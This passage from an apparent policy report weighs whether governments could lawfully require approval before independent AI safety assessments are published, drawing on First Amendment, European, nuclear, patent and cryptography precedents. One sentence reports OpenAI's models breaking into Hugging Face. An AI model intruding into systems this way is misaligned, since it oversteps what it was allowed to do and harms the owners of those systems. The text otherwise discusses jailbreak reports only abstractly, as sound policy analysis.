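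Congress could limit the rule to biological weapons, cyberattacks and a few other subjects. This would spare most researchers but still deter those working on the subjects where outside tests matter most. The number of people outside the companies who can do such tests is already limited. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

The agency would also find it hard to notice the damage. A 98% approval rate could mean that the agency was lenient, or that researchers had stopped submitting anything it might refuse.

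### What the public would see if officials held back bad results

The agency could also distort the published results by choosing which of the reports it receives to approve. Suppose ten teams each send a model 100 harmful requests and count how many it answers. Their counts vary because they use different requests: 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 17. The average failure rate is 10%. If an official blocks every report above 10%, the six remaining reports average 7.3%.

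Now suppose that a rival model has an average failure rate of 9% and that the official lets every report on it through. The rival is safer but looks worse, so a reader who carefully compared all the published figures would choose the wrong model, even though every figure is accurate. More testing wouldn't correct the error, because the official would filter the new reports in the same way.

Even an honest official who cared only about security would block unfavourable reports more often than favourable ones. A report that a model's safeguards fail may show an attacker where to attack, while a report that they work is of little use to an attacker. Neutral staff and good procedures can prevent favouritism, but they can't remove this bias, because it comes from the purpose of the review.

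An example from medicine shows how far selective publication can mislead. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 drug trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as unfavourable. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA had judged 51% positive.

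Drug companies, researchers and journals caused that bias, not officials. Turner and colleagues could measure the gap only because a government agency had a complete record. The case therefore supports an argument for telling the government about every assessment, but not for letting it decide which ones the public sees.

Withholding reports also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose one team publishes a very low failure rate, and another finds that a bug in the test program kept most of the harmful requests from reaching the model. The correction is bad news about the model, so it might need its own permit and another 60 days of review. Errors in blocked reports could last even longer. Other teams can't repeat a test they don't know about, so officials who had read a mistaken warning might keep believing it.

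An agency could avoid much of the bias by removing dangerous prompts from reports but allowing the failure rate to be published. It could also publish the number of favourable and unfavourable reports it had refused. If readers saw eight favourable and two unfavourable reports, and knew that officials had blocked half of the unfavourable ones, they could work out that the true balance was eight to four. However, the agency would have to accept that overall scores are rarely dangerous to publish, and it would then have little reason to delay most reports.

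### The same results from abroad

A national rule would also leave foreign assessors free to publish. A researcher in London or Singapore can open an account with an American chatbot, run the same test and post the result where Americans can read it. The researcher doesn't need an account to test open-weight models, such as the Chinese ones that UK AISI has tested.

Even if each foreign team is unlikely to find a particular flaw, there may be a good chance that at least one of them finds it soon. If three teams each have a 20% chance of finding and publishing the same flaw during a 60-day review, and they work independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The American team would then lose credit for publishing first, and its readers would lose two months of warning, while attackers would learn of the flaw anyway. These percentages are invented, but popular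 models attract many testers, so the chance could easily be higher.

Klyman and colleagues make the related argument that if Americans test less, hostile governments will still find the flaws, but Americans won't know about them. This is persuasive for states with their own laboratories. It is weaker for individuals with little skill, who may depend on published instructions and are the main reason to keep a working attack out of a report.

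Closing the gap would require more intrusive rules. An American assessor could send a draft to a colleague abroad to publish, so the law would have to control drafts as well as finished papers. That would affect ordinary scientific collaboration, and some assessors might move abroad. Other countries might also copy the rule. American assessors now publish tests of Chinese models freely, and the US government would find it harder to object if Beijing required anyone who did business in China to get approval before publishing tests.

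Supporters could answer that a rule can be useful without stopping every leak, because even a short delay can help, and allied governments could agree to review the same narrow class of findings. Foreign assessors also can't reproduce tests that depend on a developer's cooperation or on classified information. An approval law would work best on those findings, most of which contracts and secrecy rules already cover, and worst on tests of public models.

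## Would an approval requirement survive a free speech challenge?

In the United States, a law that required approval for every independent assessment would almost certainly be struck down. The First Amendment forbids "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts regard an official's power to forbid publication as the most serious way of doing that. A law that required approval only for material such as working instructions for a biological weapon would have a real chance of surviving, and the government can already stop its own assessors from publishing. No court has ruled on a permit for AI assessments, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about newspapers, films, a hydrogen bomb article and encryption code.

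### Why courts distrust permission to publish

In autumn 1927, a small Minneapolis paper called the Saturday Press accused the chief of police of graft and other officials of tolerating gangsters. A Minnesota statute let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance unless the publisher proved both that the charges were true and that the paper had printed them for good reasons. A judge closed the Saturday Press after nine issues. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by five votes to four according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*.

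Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of a free press was to prevent restraints before publication, like those official licensers had imposed on the English press. The victim of a libel can still sue afterwards, and the state can still prosecute. Hughes also warned that if a legislature could make publishers prove truth and motive to a judge in advance, as under Minnesota's rule, it could make them prove the same things to "an administrative officer", which would be "but a step to a complete system of censorship".

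That warning is a serious problem for anyone who wants officials to check the quality of assessments before publication. An agency that refused permission until an assessor had defended its statistics would be doing almost exactly what Hughes described. The protection against prior restraint covers false statements as well as true ones, so an assessor could publish even a badly flawed assessment and face a lawsuit later.

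Hughes allowed a few exceptions. A government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops, and a government could also act against obscenity and incitement to violence. Since then, officials who wanted to block a publication on security grounds have had to argue that it is comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime.

An assessor's findings count as speech even when they are mostly numbers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The First Amendment therefore protects a table of benchmark scores in much the same way as it protects a newspaper article.

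### What the government failed to prove about the Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, the U.S. government asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Court orders halted the Times's series for 15 days. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), four days after hearing the case. In a three-paragraph joint opinion, the Court repeated that prior restraints carry "a heavy presumption" against their validity and found that the government hadn't overcome it.

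All nine justices also wrote their own opinions, and the details of the test come from those. Justice Potter Stewart believed that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, but lower courts have often used that phrase as the test. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship at sea. He complained that the government had argued only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm.

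Most AI assessments would be hard to restrain under either version. Suppose a report shows that one public model gives better help with pathogens than its rivals. To cause harm, someone with bad intentions would have to read the report, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, and succeed in a laboratory. Each step depends on another decision or on luck, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate. Publishing a working attack on software that controls hospital equipment would come much closer to causing direct and immediate damage, because a reader could use it the same day.

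The case gives supporters of approval one argument. The government had sued without relying on any statute that authorized it to block publication, and White voted against it "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. Justice Thurgood Marshall voted with the newspapers largely because Congress had refused to give the president this power. Three of the six votes therefore depended at least partly on the lack of a statute, which an approval law would supply. That law would still face the presumption against prior restraints, because the Minnesota restraint that the Court struck down was also authorized by statute.

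White added that a newspaper that defeated an injunction could still face prosecution after publishing. Assessors could too. It is already a federal crime, for example, to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime.

### Why a judge stopped the hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later, The Progressive magazine planned to publish Howard Morland's "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". In February 1979, its managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued. An assessor who asks a government expert whether a report is safe to publish takes a similar risk, because the expert's warning may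 become evidence in a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication of the technical passages in Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb "in the basement" from the article. But he found that it contained concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build a weapon sooner. Morland had worked partly from public sources, but Warren did not consider that decisive, because recognising the relevant facts and putting them together had taken skill. This reasoning supports the mosaic argument for reviewing assessments.

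Warren thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because the papers described events at least three years old and the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. The most important difference was that Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear secrets. Warren also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, but a mistaken ruling in its favor might help cause a nuclear war.

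This reasoning has the same weakness as the argument that even a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies reviewing a report. Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" help another country, the kind of language Brennan had rejected. Warren seemed uneasy about the choice and first offered to appoint five mediators, but at least one side did not accept.

The order lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the government dropped its case after other newspapers printed the secret information, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right, so his decision binds no other judge.

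The closest equivalent in an AI assessment would be a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous, written by a model and confirmed by experts to work. A court might well block publication of the protocol. It would have much less reason to block the finding that the model could write one, just as Warren didn't stop The Progressive from arguing that nuclear secrecy was a sham.

A judge would also have to ask whether the order would work. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), which concerned news about a murder case, the Supreme Court considered how effective a ban would be and whether milder measures would be enough. The government would struggle to show that an order would be effective if the assessment tested a public model, because foreign teams can repeat the test.

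### Short deadlines and the burden of proof

A permit system can also fail because of its procedures. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it and was convicted, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman could challenge the whole system even though he hadn't applied for a licence, and an assessor could challenge an approval law in the same way.

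Maryland's board had no deadline. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film's distributor waited four months for a first court decision and six months for a final one. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, so the board was apparently refusing films it had no right to refuse. Few people would pay for such a fight over one film, and the justices recognised that even a wrong refusal might therefore become final.

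The Court required three safeguards. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any ban before a judge rules must last only as long as the judge needs to decide, and the ruling must come promptly. In court, the censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. It allowed a hearing within a day and required a decision within two days of the hearing's end.

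Under these rules, an overworked agency could not suppress a report by failing to answer, because it would have to sue before the deadline or let the assessor publish. The approval requirement would then work more like a short embargo during which the government could ask a judge for a ban. The deadline would probably have to be very short. The Court said that suitable time limits depend on the industry, and that a distributor who wins too late may have missed the best time to show a film. Similarly, an assessor who wins too late may have missed the best time to publish if the developer is about to replace the model.

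To block an accurate report about a dangerous model, the government would need both a fair procedure and proof of exceptional harm, because the report is protected speech. Justice Brennan, who wrote the *Freedman* opinion, explained six years later in a footnote in the Pentagon Papers case that *Freedman* didn't fit a ban on protected speech. Film boards were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, so a quick and fair procedure could separate lawful films from unlawful ones.

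### A permit to publish encryption code

The closest precedent in computer science began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to discuss it with other researchers. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition and said that even the academic paper about it needed a licence. They withdrew the claim about the paper only after Bernstein sued.

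The government later moved the rules to the Commerce Department, which treated posting source code on the internet as an export. Officials could refuse a licence if publication was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that this standard gave officials almost unlimited discretion. An AI law that let an agency block findings "contrary to national security" would have the same defect. The table compares the encryption rules with Maryland's.

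| | What *Freedman* requires | Maryland's film board | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for officials | Short and fixed | None | 90 days, but none once officials referred a case to the president |
| Court review | Prompt | Available, but slow | None |
| Who starts the court case | The censor | The exhibitor | Nobody could |

The Supreme Court has since divided over whether officials must always be the ones to go to court. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide that question, because the encryption rules already failed on time limits and court review.

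The government had argued that source code is different from other writing because it can make a computer do something. The judges answered that programmers also read code to learn how a method works, and that a little "direct functionality" doesn't remove free speech protection. That reasoning would help an assessor who publishes test scripts or an agent harness. The court did not decide whether it would protect object code, the machine-readable version that people rarely read. The government never claimed that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, so the case didn't test the national security exception.

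The panel opinion in *Bernstein* is useful for its reasoning but is not binding precedent. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the three-judge panel's opinion later in 1999, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. Another federal appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, and that ruling still stands.

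### People who promised to ask first

Courts are much more willing to allow censorship when the author has worked for the government. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977, he published *Decent Interval*, a critical book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that Snepp must hand over all the profits and submit future writings for review.

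The majority reasoned that Snepp had accepted a position of trust and that the CIA needed a way to check what its former officers revealed. It upheld the agreement as a reasonable way to protect secrets and barely discussed prior restraint. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three dissenters, objected that the Court was enforcing a prior restraint on a citizen's right to criticise the government. The Court decided the case without full written arguments or a hearing, which is one reason scholars still criticise it.

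Similar duties now apply to many people who have held security clearances. A former official must submit a manuscript for review before showing it to an editor or anyone else without clearance. Reviewers look for classified material, often consult other agencies, and return a list of cuts. The author can negotiate, appeal inside the agency and eventually sue. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court said that the CIA should answer within 30 days, but that the author, not the agency, had to be the one to go to court.

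In practice, reviews can take much longer than that. Five former officials sued in 2019 over the review systems at the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. One, Melvin Goodman, had waited about 11 months for the CIA to review a book. Another, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to review a book criticizing the government's use of torture. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted that the officials had a right to sue but upheld all four systems as reasonable under *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

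The review of John Bolton's memoir shows how political interests can affect the process. Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, submitted the book for review on 30 December 2019. By late April 2020, after several rounds of changes, a career official had concluded that it contained no classified information. The White House then began a second review. Bolton published without final clearance in June. Judge Royce Lamberth refused to stop the book because hundreds of thousands of copies had already gone out, though he thought Bolton had probably broken his nondisclosure agreement. The career official later alleged that political appointees had improperly interfered, and in 2021 the Justice Department dropped its claim to the book's profits.

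While they remain in their jobs, CAISI's staff have a weaker free speech claim than Bolton had. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The staff would therefore have had little hope of using a free speech claim to overturn the June order to pause CAISI's public reports. An outside assessor who signed a secrecy agreement to join a classified programme, such as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would probably have to submit to review, as Snepp had to.

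Former CAISI staff who never handled classified material are a harder case. *Snepp* refers broadly to protecting important government interests, so the government could argue that the need to protect unreleased models and developers' secrets justifies a similar duty. But later decisions on intelligence officers have mostly allowed agencies to remove only classified information. A court might therefore reject a rule requiring lifelong approval for everything a former AI evaluator wrote about AI.

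### Tests of public models, and paid auditors

An assessor who pays for an ordinary account and tests a public model has made no promise to the government, so *Snepp* would not apply. A general approval requirement would be a prior restraint on accurate information about products that millions of people use. The law on this point is about as clear as it can be without a ruling on the exact question.

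Lawyers would disagree more about a narrow statute. Congress might, for example, require approval only for previously unpublished instructions that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, give officials five days to respond, and make them prove the danger to a judge. Supporters would rely on *Progressive* and on White's remark about congressional authorization. Opponents would reply that *Progressive* is a single trial court's decision, that a model's output is already available to anyone who asks the right question, and that officials would have to review many harmless reports to find the few dangerous ones. Much would depend on which reports had to be submitted. If the agency could demand every assessment that mentioned biology, only the statute's grounds for refusal would be narrow.

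The government could also argue that a paid audit is commercial speech because customers use it when deciding what to buy. Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale, such as advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court remarked that the usual rule against prior restraint may not apply to such speech.

The commercial speech argument is weaker than it looks, since a report that criticises a model isn't an advertisement for it. Courts have also been defining commercial speech more narrowly in recent disputes over laws that force companies to disclose information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a 2024 decision that blocked a California law on social media reports because the reports were not commercial speech. In March 2026, however, a judge refused xAI's request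 to block another California law, treating summaries of AI training data as probably commercial. xAI appealed, and the outcome could indirectly affect auditors, although a law that compels disclosure raises different problems from one that forbids it.

Licensing auditors wouldn't necessarily solve the government's problem either. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Lowe from publishing investment newsletters after revoking his registration as an adviser. The Supreme Court read the statute as not covering genuine newsletters that gave general advice. Three justices would have ruled that applying it to Lowe violated the First Amendment. By analogy, the government can probably license people who perform official audits for particular developers, but it would have trouble requiring a licence to publish general research on public models.

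### Access in exchange for silence

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI or Anthropic may ask an assessor to sign a confidentiality agreement. Courts can usually enforce such agreements. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a source to sue two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. An assessor who agrees to let a developer approve an assessment before publication would therefore find it hard to escape the contract on free speech grounds.

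The answer changes if officials are responsible for the clause. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. A White House official is allowed to try to persuade a developer to withhold a report. But if the official threatened to delay the developer's next model unless the developer silenced an assessor, the assessor might have a good claim. The threat would be difficult to prove because such conversations usually happen in private.

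The government might instead make approval an explicit condition of something it provides, such as money, a cleared laboratory or an early look at a model. Lawyers call such a condition unconstitutional if the government uses the benefit to control speech that it couldn't restrict directly. Stanford University challenged one in a contract worth about $1.5 million that the National Institutes of Health offered it for research on an artificial heart device. The contract required 45 days' notice before Stanford published preliminary findings and let an official block publication. In *Board of Trustees of Leland Stanford Junior University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge rejected the clause as a vague and excessive restraint on scientific speech and ordered the agency to award Stanford the contract without it.

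That case comes close to an approval rule for government-funded AI assessments, but a single trial judge decided it, and the findings were not classified. A condition would be easier to defend if it covered only what the assessor learned through the government's help. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge forbid a newspaper to publish information it had obtained only through the court's evidence-gathering process. The newspaper could still publish the same information if it got it from another source.

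The same distinction could settle many cases in which an assessor used both a confidential version of a model and a public one. The assessor would need permission to publish results from the confidential version but not from the public one. Conclusions that drew on both would be harder, a problem METR faced with its GPT-5.6 report. A court would have no simple way to decide how much of an expert's overall judgement came from each source.

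A broader condition would probably fail. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. Requiring an assessor to submit all future work on AI in return for access to one model would have a similar fault.

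### The case that limits could be made lawful

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about restrictions than most of these cases suggest, though they accept that classifying AI research would face the strict Pentagon Papers test. They want lawmakers to write evidence of the danger into the scheme, because judges are unlikely to accept speculation. In September 2025, they found "no demonstration of AI destruction at this point". The government can now cite more evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But that incident is evidence that a model can do harm, not that publishing a test of the model would cause harm.

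The most useful precedent Mark and Scher cite is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A group wanted to teach peaceful methods of resolving disputes to organisations that the United States had labelled terrorist, and the Supreme Court upheld a law that made this a crime. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher infer that a court might accept some speculative harms, especially AI help with biological weapons, as a strong enough reason to restrict a model's release.

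*Holder* gives much less support to an approval requirement for assessments. The law in that case covered help given to, or coordinated with, a listed terrorist group, and the Court stressed that it did not restrict independent speech. A paper that anyone can read on a university's website isn't addressed to a terrorist group. The law also punished a defined crime and did not require anyone to get an official's permission before speaking.

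Mark and Scher also point to cases in which courts upheld controls on software because of what it did. Judges have allowed restrictions on programs that unlock copy-protected films, for example. A court might use that reasoning to uphold a permit requirement for publishing a program that automatically breaks a model's safeguards. The reasoning would be much harder to apply to prose that explains how often the safeguards failed.

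Their argument is strongest for release approval. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because people don't use long lists of parameters to communicate ideas. The Cato Institute disagrees and regards AI tools themselves as speech. It made that argument in June 2026, after the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked access to them for all users. A written assessment is ordinary speech either way, so the government could be allowed to block a model's release but not a report on it.

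### Approval under European law

European countries have somewhat more room to require approval. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it by law when this is "necessary in a democratic society". The permitted reasons include national security, public safety and protecting information received in confidence, so a rule about confidential models would be easier to defend than in the United States.

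The leading case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer. The Observer and the Guardian reported some of its allegations in 1986, and English courts ordered them to stop while the government pursued its case. The book came out in the United States in July 1987, but the orders stayed in force until October 1988. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 doesn't ban prior restraints outright, but they need "the most careful scrutiny".

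The judges voted 14 to 10 to accept the orders from before the American publication, when the government could still hope to keep the material secret. They unanimously found that the later orders violated Article 10, because by then anyone could get the book from abroad. The Court also described news as "a perishable commodity" that could lose all its value through even a short delay. An assessor in London could make both arguments against a slow review of a test that foreign teams had already published.

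A court would thus judge a British or French approval law more by whether it was proportionate than by a near-total presumption against it. A short, clearly defined review of detailed weapons methods, with quick access to a judge, could plausibly survive, but a general permit requirement for assessments probably would not. In *Association Ekin v. France* (2001), the European Court ruled against a French law that gave the interior minister broad power to ban foreign publications. French courts had overturned the ban on the publisher's book, but only after more than nine years.

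## How have nuclear science, patents, cryptography and biology handled publication?

Scher argues for pre-publication review of AI research by citing two American precedents: the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear secrets, and the Invention Secrecy Act, which covers patent applications. Both laws apply to private citizens. In cryptography and biology, the US government has relied mainly on funding conditions and researchers' cooperation, so those fields are examples of review that authors can usually refuse.

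### Nuclear weapons

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before the government told them to. In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold their work on chain reactions so that Nazi Germany couldn't use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring.

A second attempt worked better. Mark and Scher recount that, starting in February 1940, scientists withheld several important papers. One showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite suitable for a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Later in 1940, American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee that could ask for publication to wait until after the war. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing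 work on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

Congress replaced this voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, and the government must own or control it. Restricted Data is secret from its creation, even if the author is an academic with no federal funding, as the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains.

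A physicist who works out a new way to trigger a bomb therefore already holds Restricted Data, and can ask the Energy Department whether any of it can be published. The department must declassify whatever can be published without "undue risk to the common defense and security". If the physicist publishes without asking, the attorney general can seek a court order, or prosecutors can bring charges. The maximum sentence is ten years if the physicist had reason to believe the information would harm the United States or help another country, and life if the physicist intended either result.

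The government has rarely used these powers against outsiders. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe in Scientific American, although Bethe had used only public information. The magazine cut several passages, and the commission supervised the burning of 3,000 copies already printed. The order against The Progressive in 1979 was the main court test. In 2001, the Energy Department classified privately generated information about a method of enriching uranium with lasers, one of the few known cases of its kind.

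It is hard to tell how much the secrecy achieved. Between 1964 and 1967, at the request of a US weapons laboratory, three young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets produced a credible bomb design from public literature. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Mark and Scher note that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist or other private group having one. They acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. A group with a good design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard.

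That bottleneck is a major difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Someone who reads a working method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards may need only an account to use it. A leaked method is therefore more useful to an attacker than a leaked bomb design, but it is also easier for others to rediscover, so it is unlikely to stay secret as long.

The government also knew far more about nuclear bombs than anyone outside it, because it had built them. Its officials could list the facts that mattered and recognise them in an article. Private companies hold most of the knowledge about leading AI models, and a list of dangerous findings would need constant revision as models changed. The nuclear comparison fits best when an assessment contains weapons information. If a model produced an accurate new bomb design and an assessor published it, the Atomic Energy Act could already apply. The assessor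 might not recognise the problem, since some of the guides that officials use to identify nuclear secrets are classified.

### Patent applications

To get a patent, an inventor has to disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Congress allowed secrecy orders on patent applications during both world wars and made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, and the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual *Secrecy Orders* (2022) gives the details. The procedure has five steps.

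1. Patent Office staff screen each new application for subjects that might affect national security.
2. They show sensitive applications to defence agencies. During the review, the office can't publish the application until six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later.
3. If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office has to order secrecy and withhold the patent.
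4. The order lasts a year. The agency can renew it for another year as often as it decides that the national interest requires.
5. The inventor can petition to have the order lifted and, after a refusal, has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

A defence agency can effectively judge its own decision to keep an invention secret, because the Patent Office forwards petitions about secrecy orders to the appropriate defence agency to decide, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). An inventor may also struggle to argue against an order without knowing the reason for it. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) notes that the list of subjects used to screen patent applications is classified. The 1971 edition is public and includes solar generators and inflatable rafts.

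An order covers the invention itself, so the inventor can't describe it in a journal article instead. An inventor who knowingly does so faces up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both, and may also lose the patent and any claim to compensation. The mildest type of order mainly prevents illegal exports and otherwise allows wide use of the information. The agency will sometimes lift an order if the inventor removes the sensitive passages and the rest still explains how to make the invention.

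An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the U.S. Code lets the inventor sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) called this right "more illusory than real", in a passage that Nestor quotes. It is difficult to prove a loss on a product that the inventor could not show to customers or investors. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes a 1980 case, *Constant v. United States*, in which the court accepted that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could justify a claim. The inventor still recovered nothing after trial, because the evidence of damage was too speculative. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists'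 *Invention Secrecy*.

The table uses Patent Office figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

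The total has since risen to 6,543, and private inventors received 18 new orders in fiscal 2025, according to *Your patent sucks* (2026) by the patent lawyer Steve Hansen. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. The 356 new orders in 2024 amounted to only about one for every 1,700 applications, based on the 600,000 applications a year reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). A former commissioner of patents told a court that only a few dozen of about 10,000 employees work on this.

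These figures partly support the view that a small office can screen a huge volume of documents and interfere with very few. But the government rarely gives up control. Over the five years it lifted an average of 16 orders a year, or about one in 380 of those in force. Inventions may be worth little by the time their orders are lifted. When the Federation of American Scientists asked about the orders lifted in 2018, the Patent Office had no record of a patent on any of the inventions.

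The best evidence on the wider effects comes from the Second World War, when the government imposed more than 11,000 secrecy orders, nearly all of which it lifted soon after the war. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the programme seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, but it also slowed later inventions that built on the secret ones. Inventors moved away from the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. An approval rule for assessments might likewise reduce research in the subjects it covered for years after officials relaxed it.

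The comparison with AI assessments is weaker on timing. The Patent Office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so a security review of a few months often delays nothing. A delay of that length could make an AI assessment obsolete. Inventors also undergo review as part of asking the government for a valuable monopoly, and a scientist who doesn't want a patent can publish without entering the system. Some inventors can publish first and apply later, and Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 widened this gap by allowing more disclosures before filing. An assessor who tests a public model asks the government for nothing, so an approval law would have to create a duty to submit as well as the power to refuse.

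### Cryptography

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because academics published findings about a technology that the government used, businesses wanted and enemies could exploit. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces the dispute between academics and the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, few people outside the agency worked in the field.

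In 1977, a professional society of engineers planned a symposium with several important papers on encryption. A member named Joseph Meyer warned the society that presenting them might break arms export law. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, but the agency's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted independently. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters if the government sued.

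The government did use the Invention Secrecy Act the following year. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university's foundation applied for a patent. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order with no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Davida and the engineers protested publicly. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

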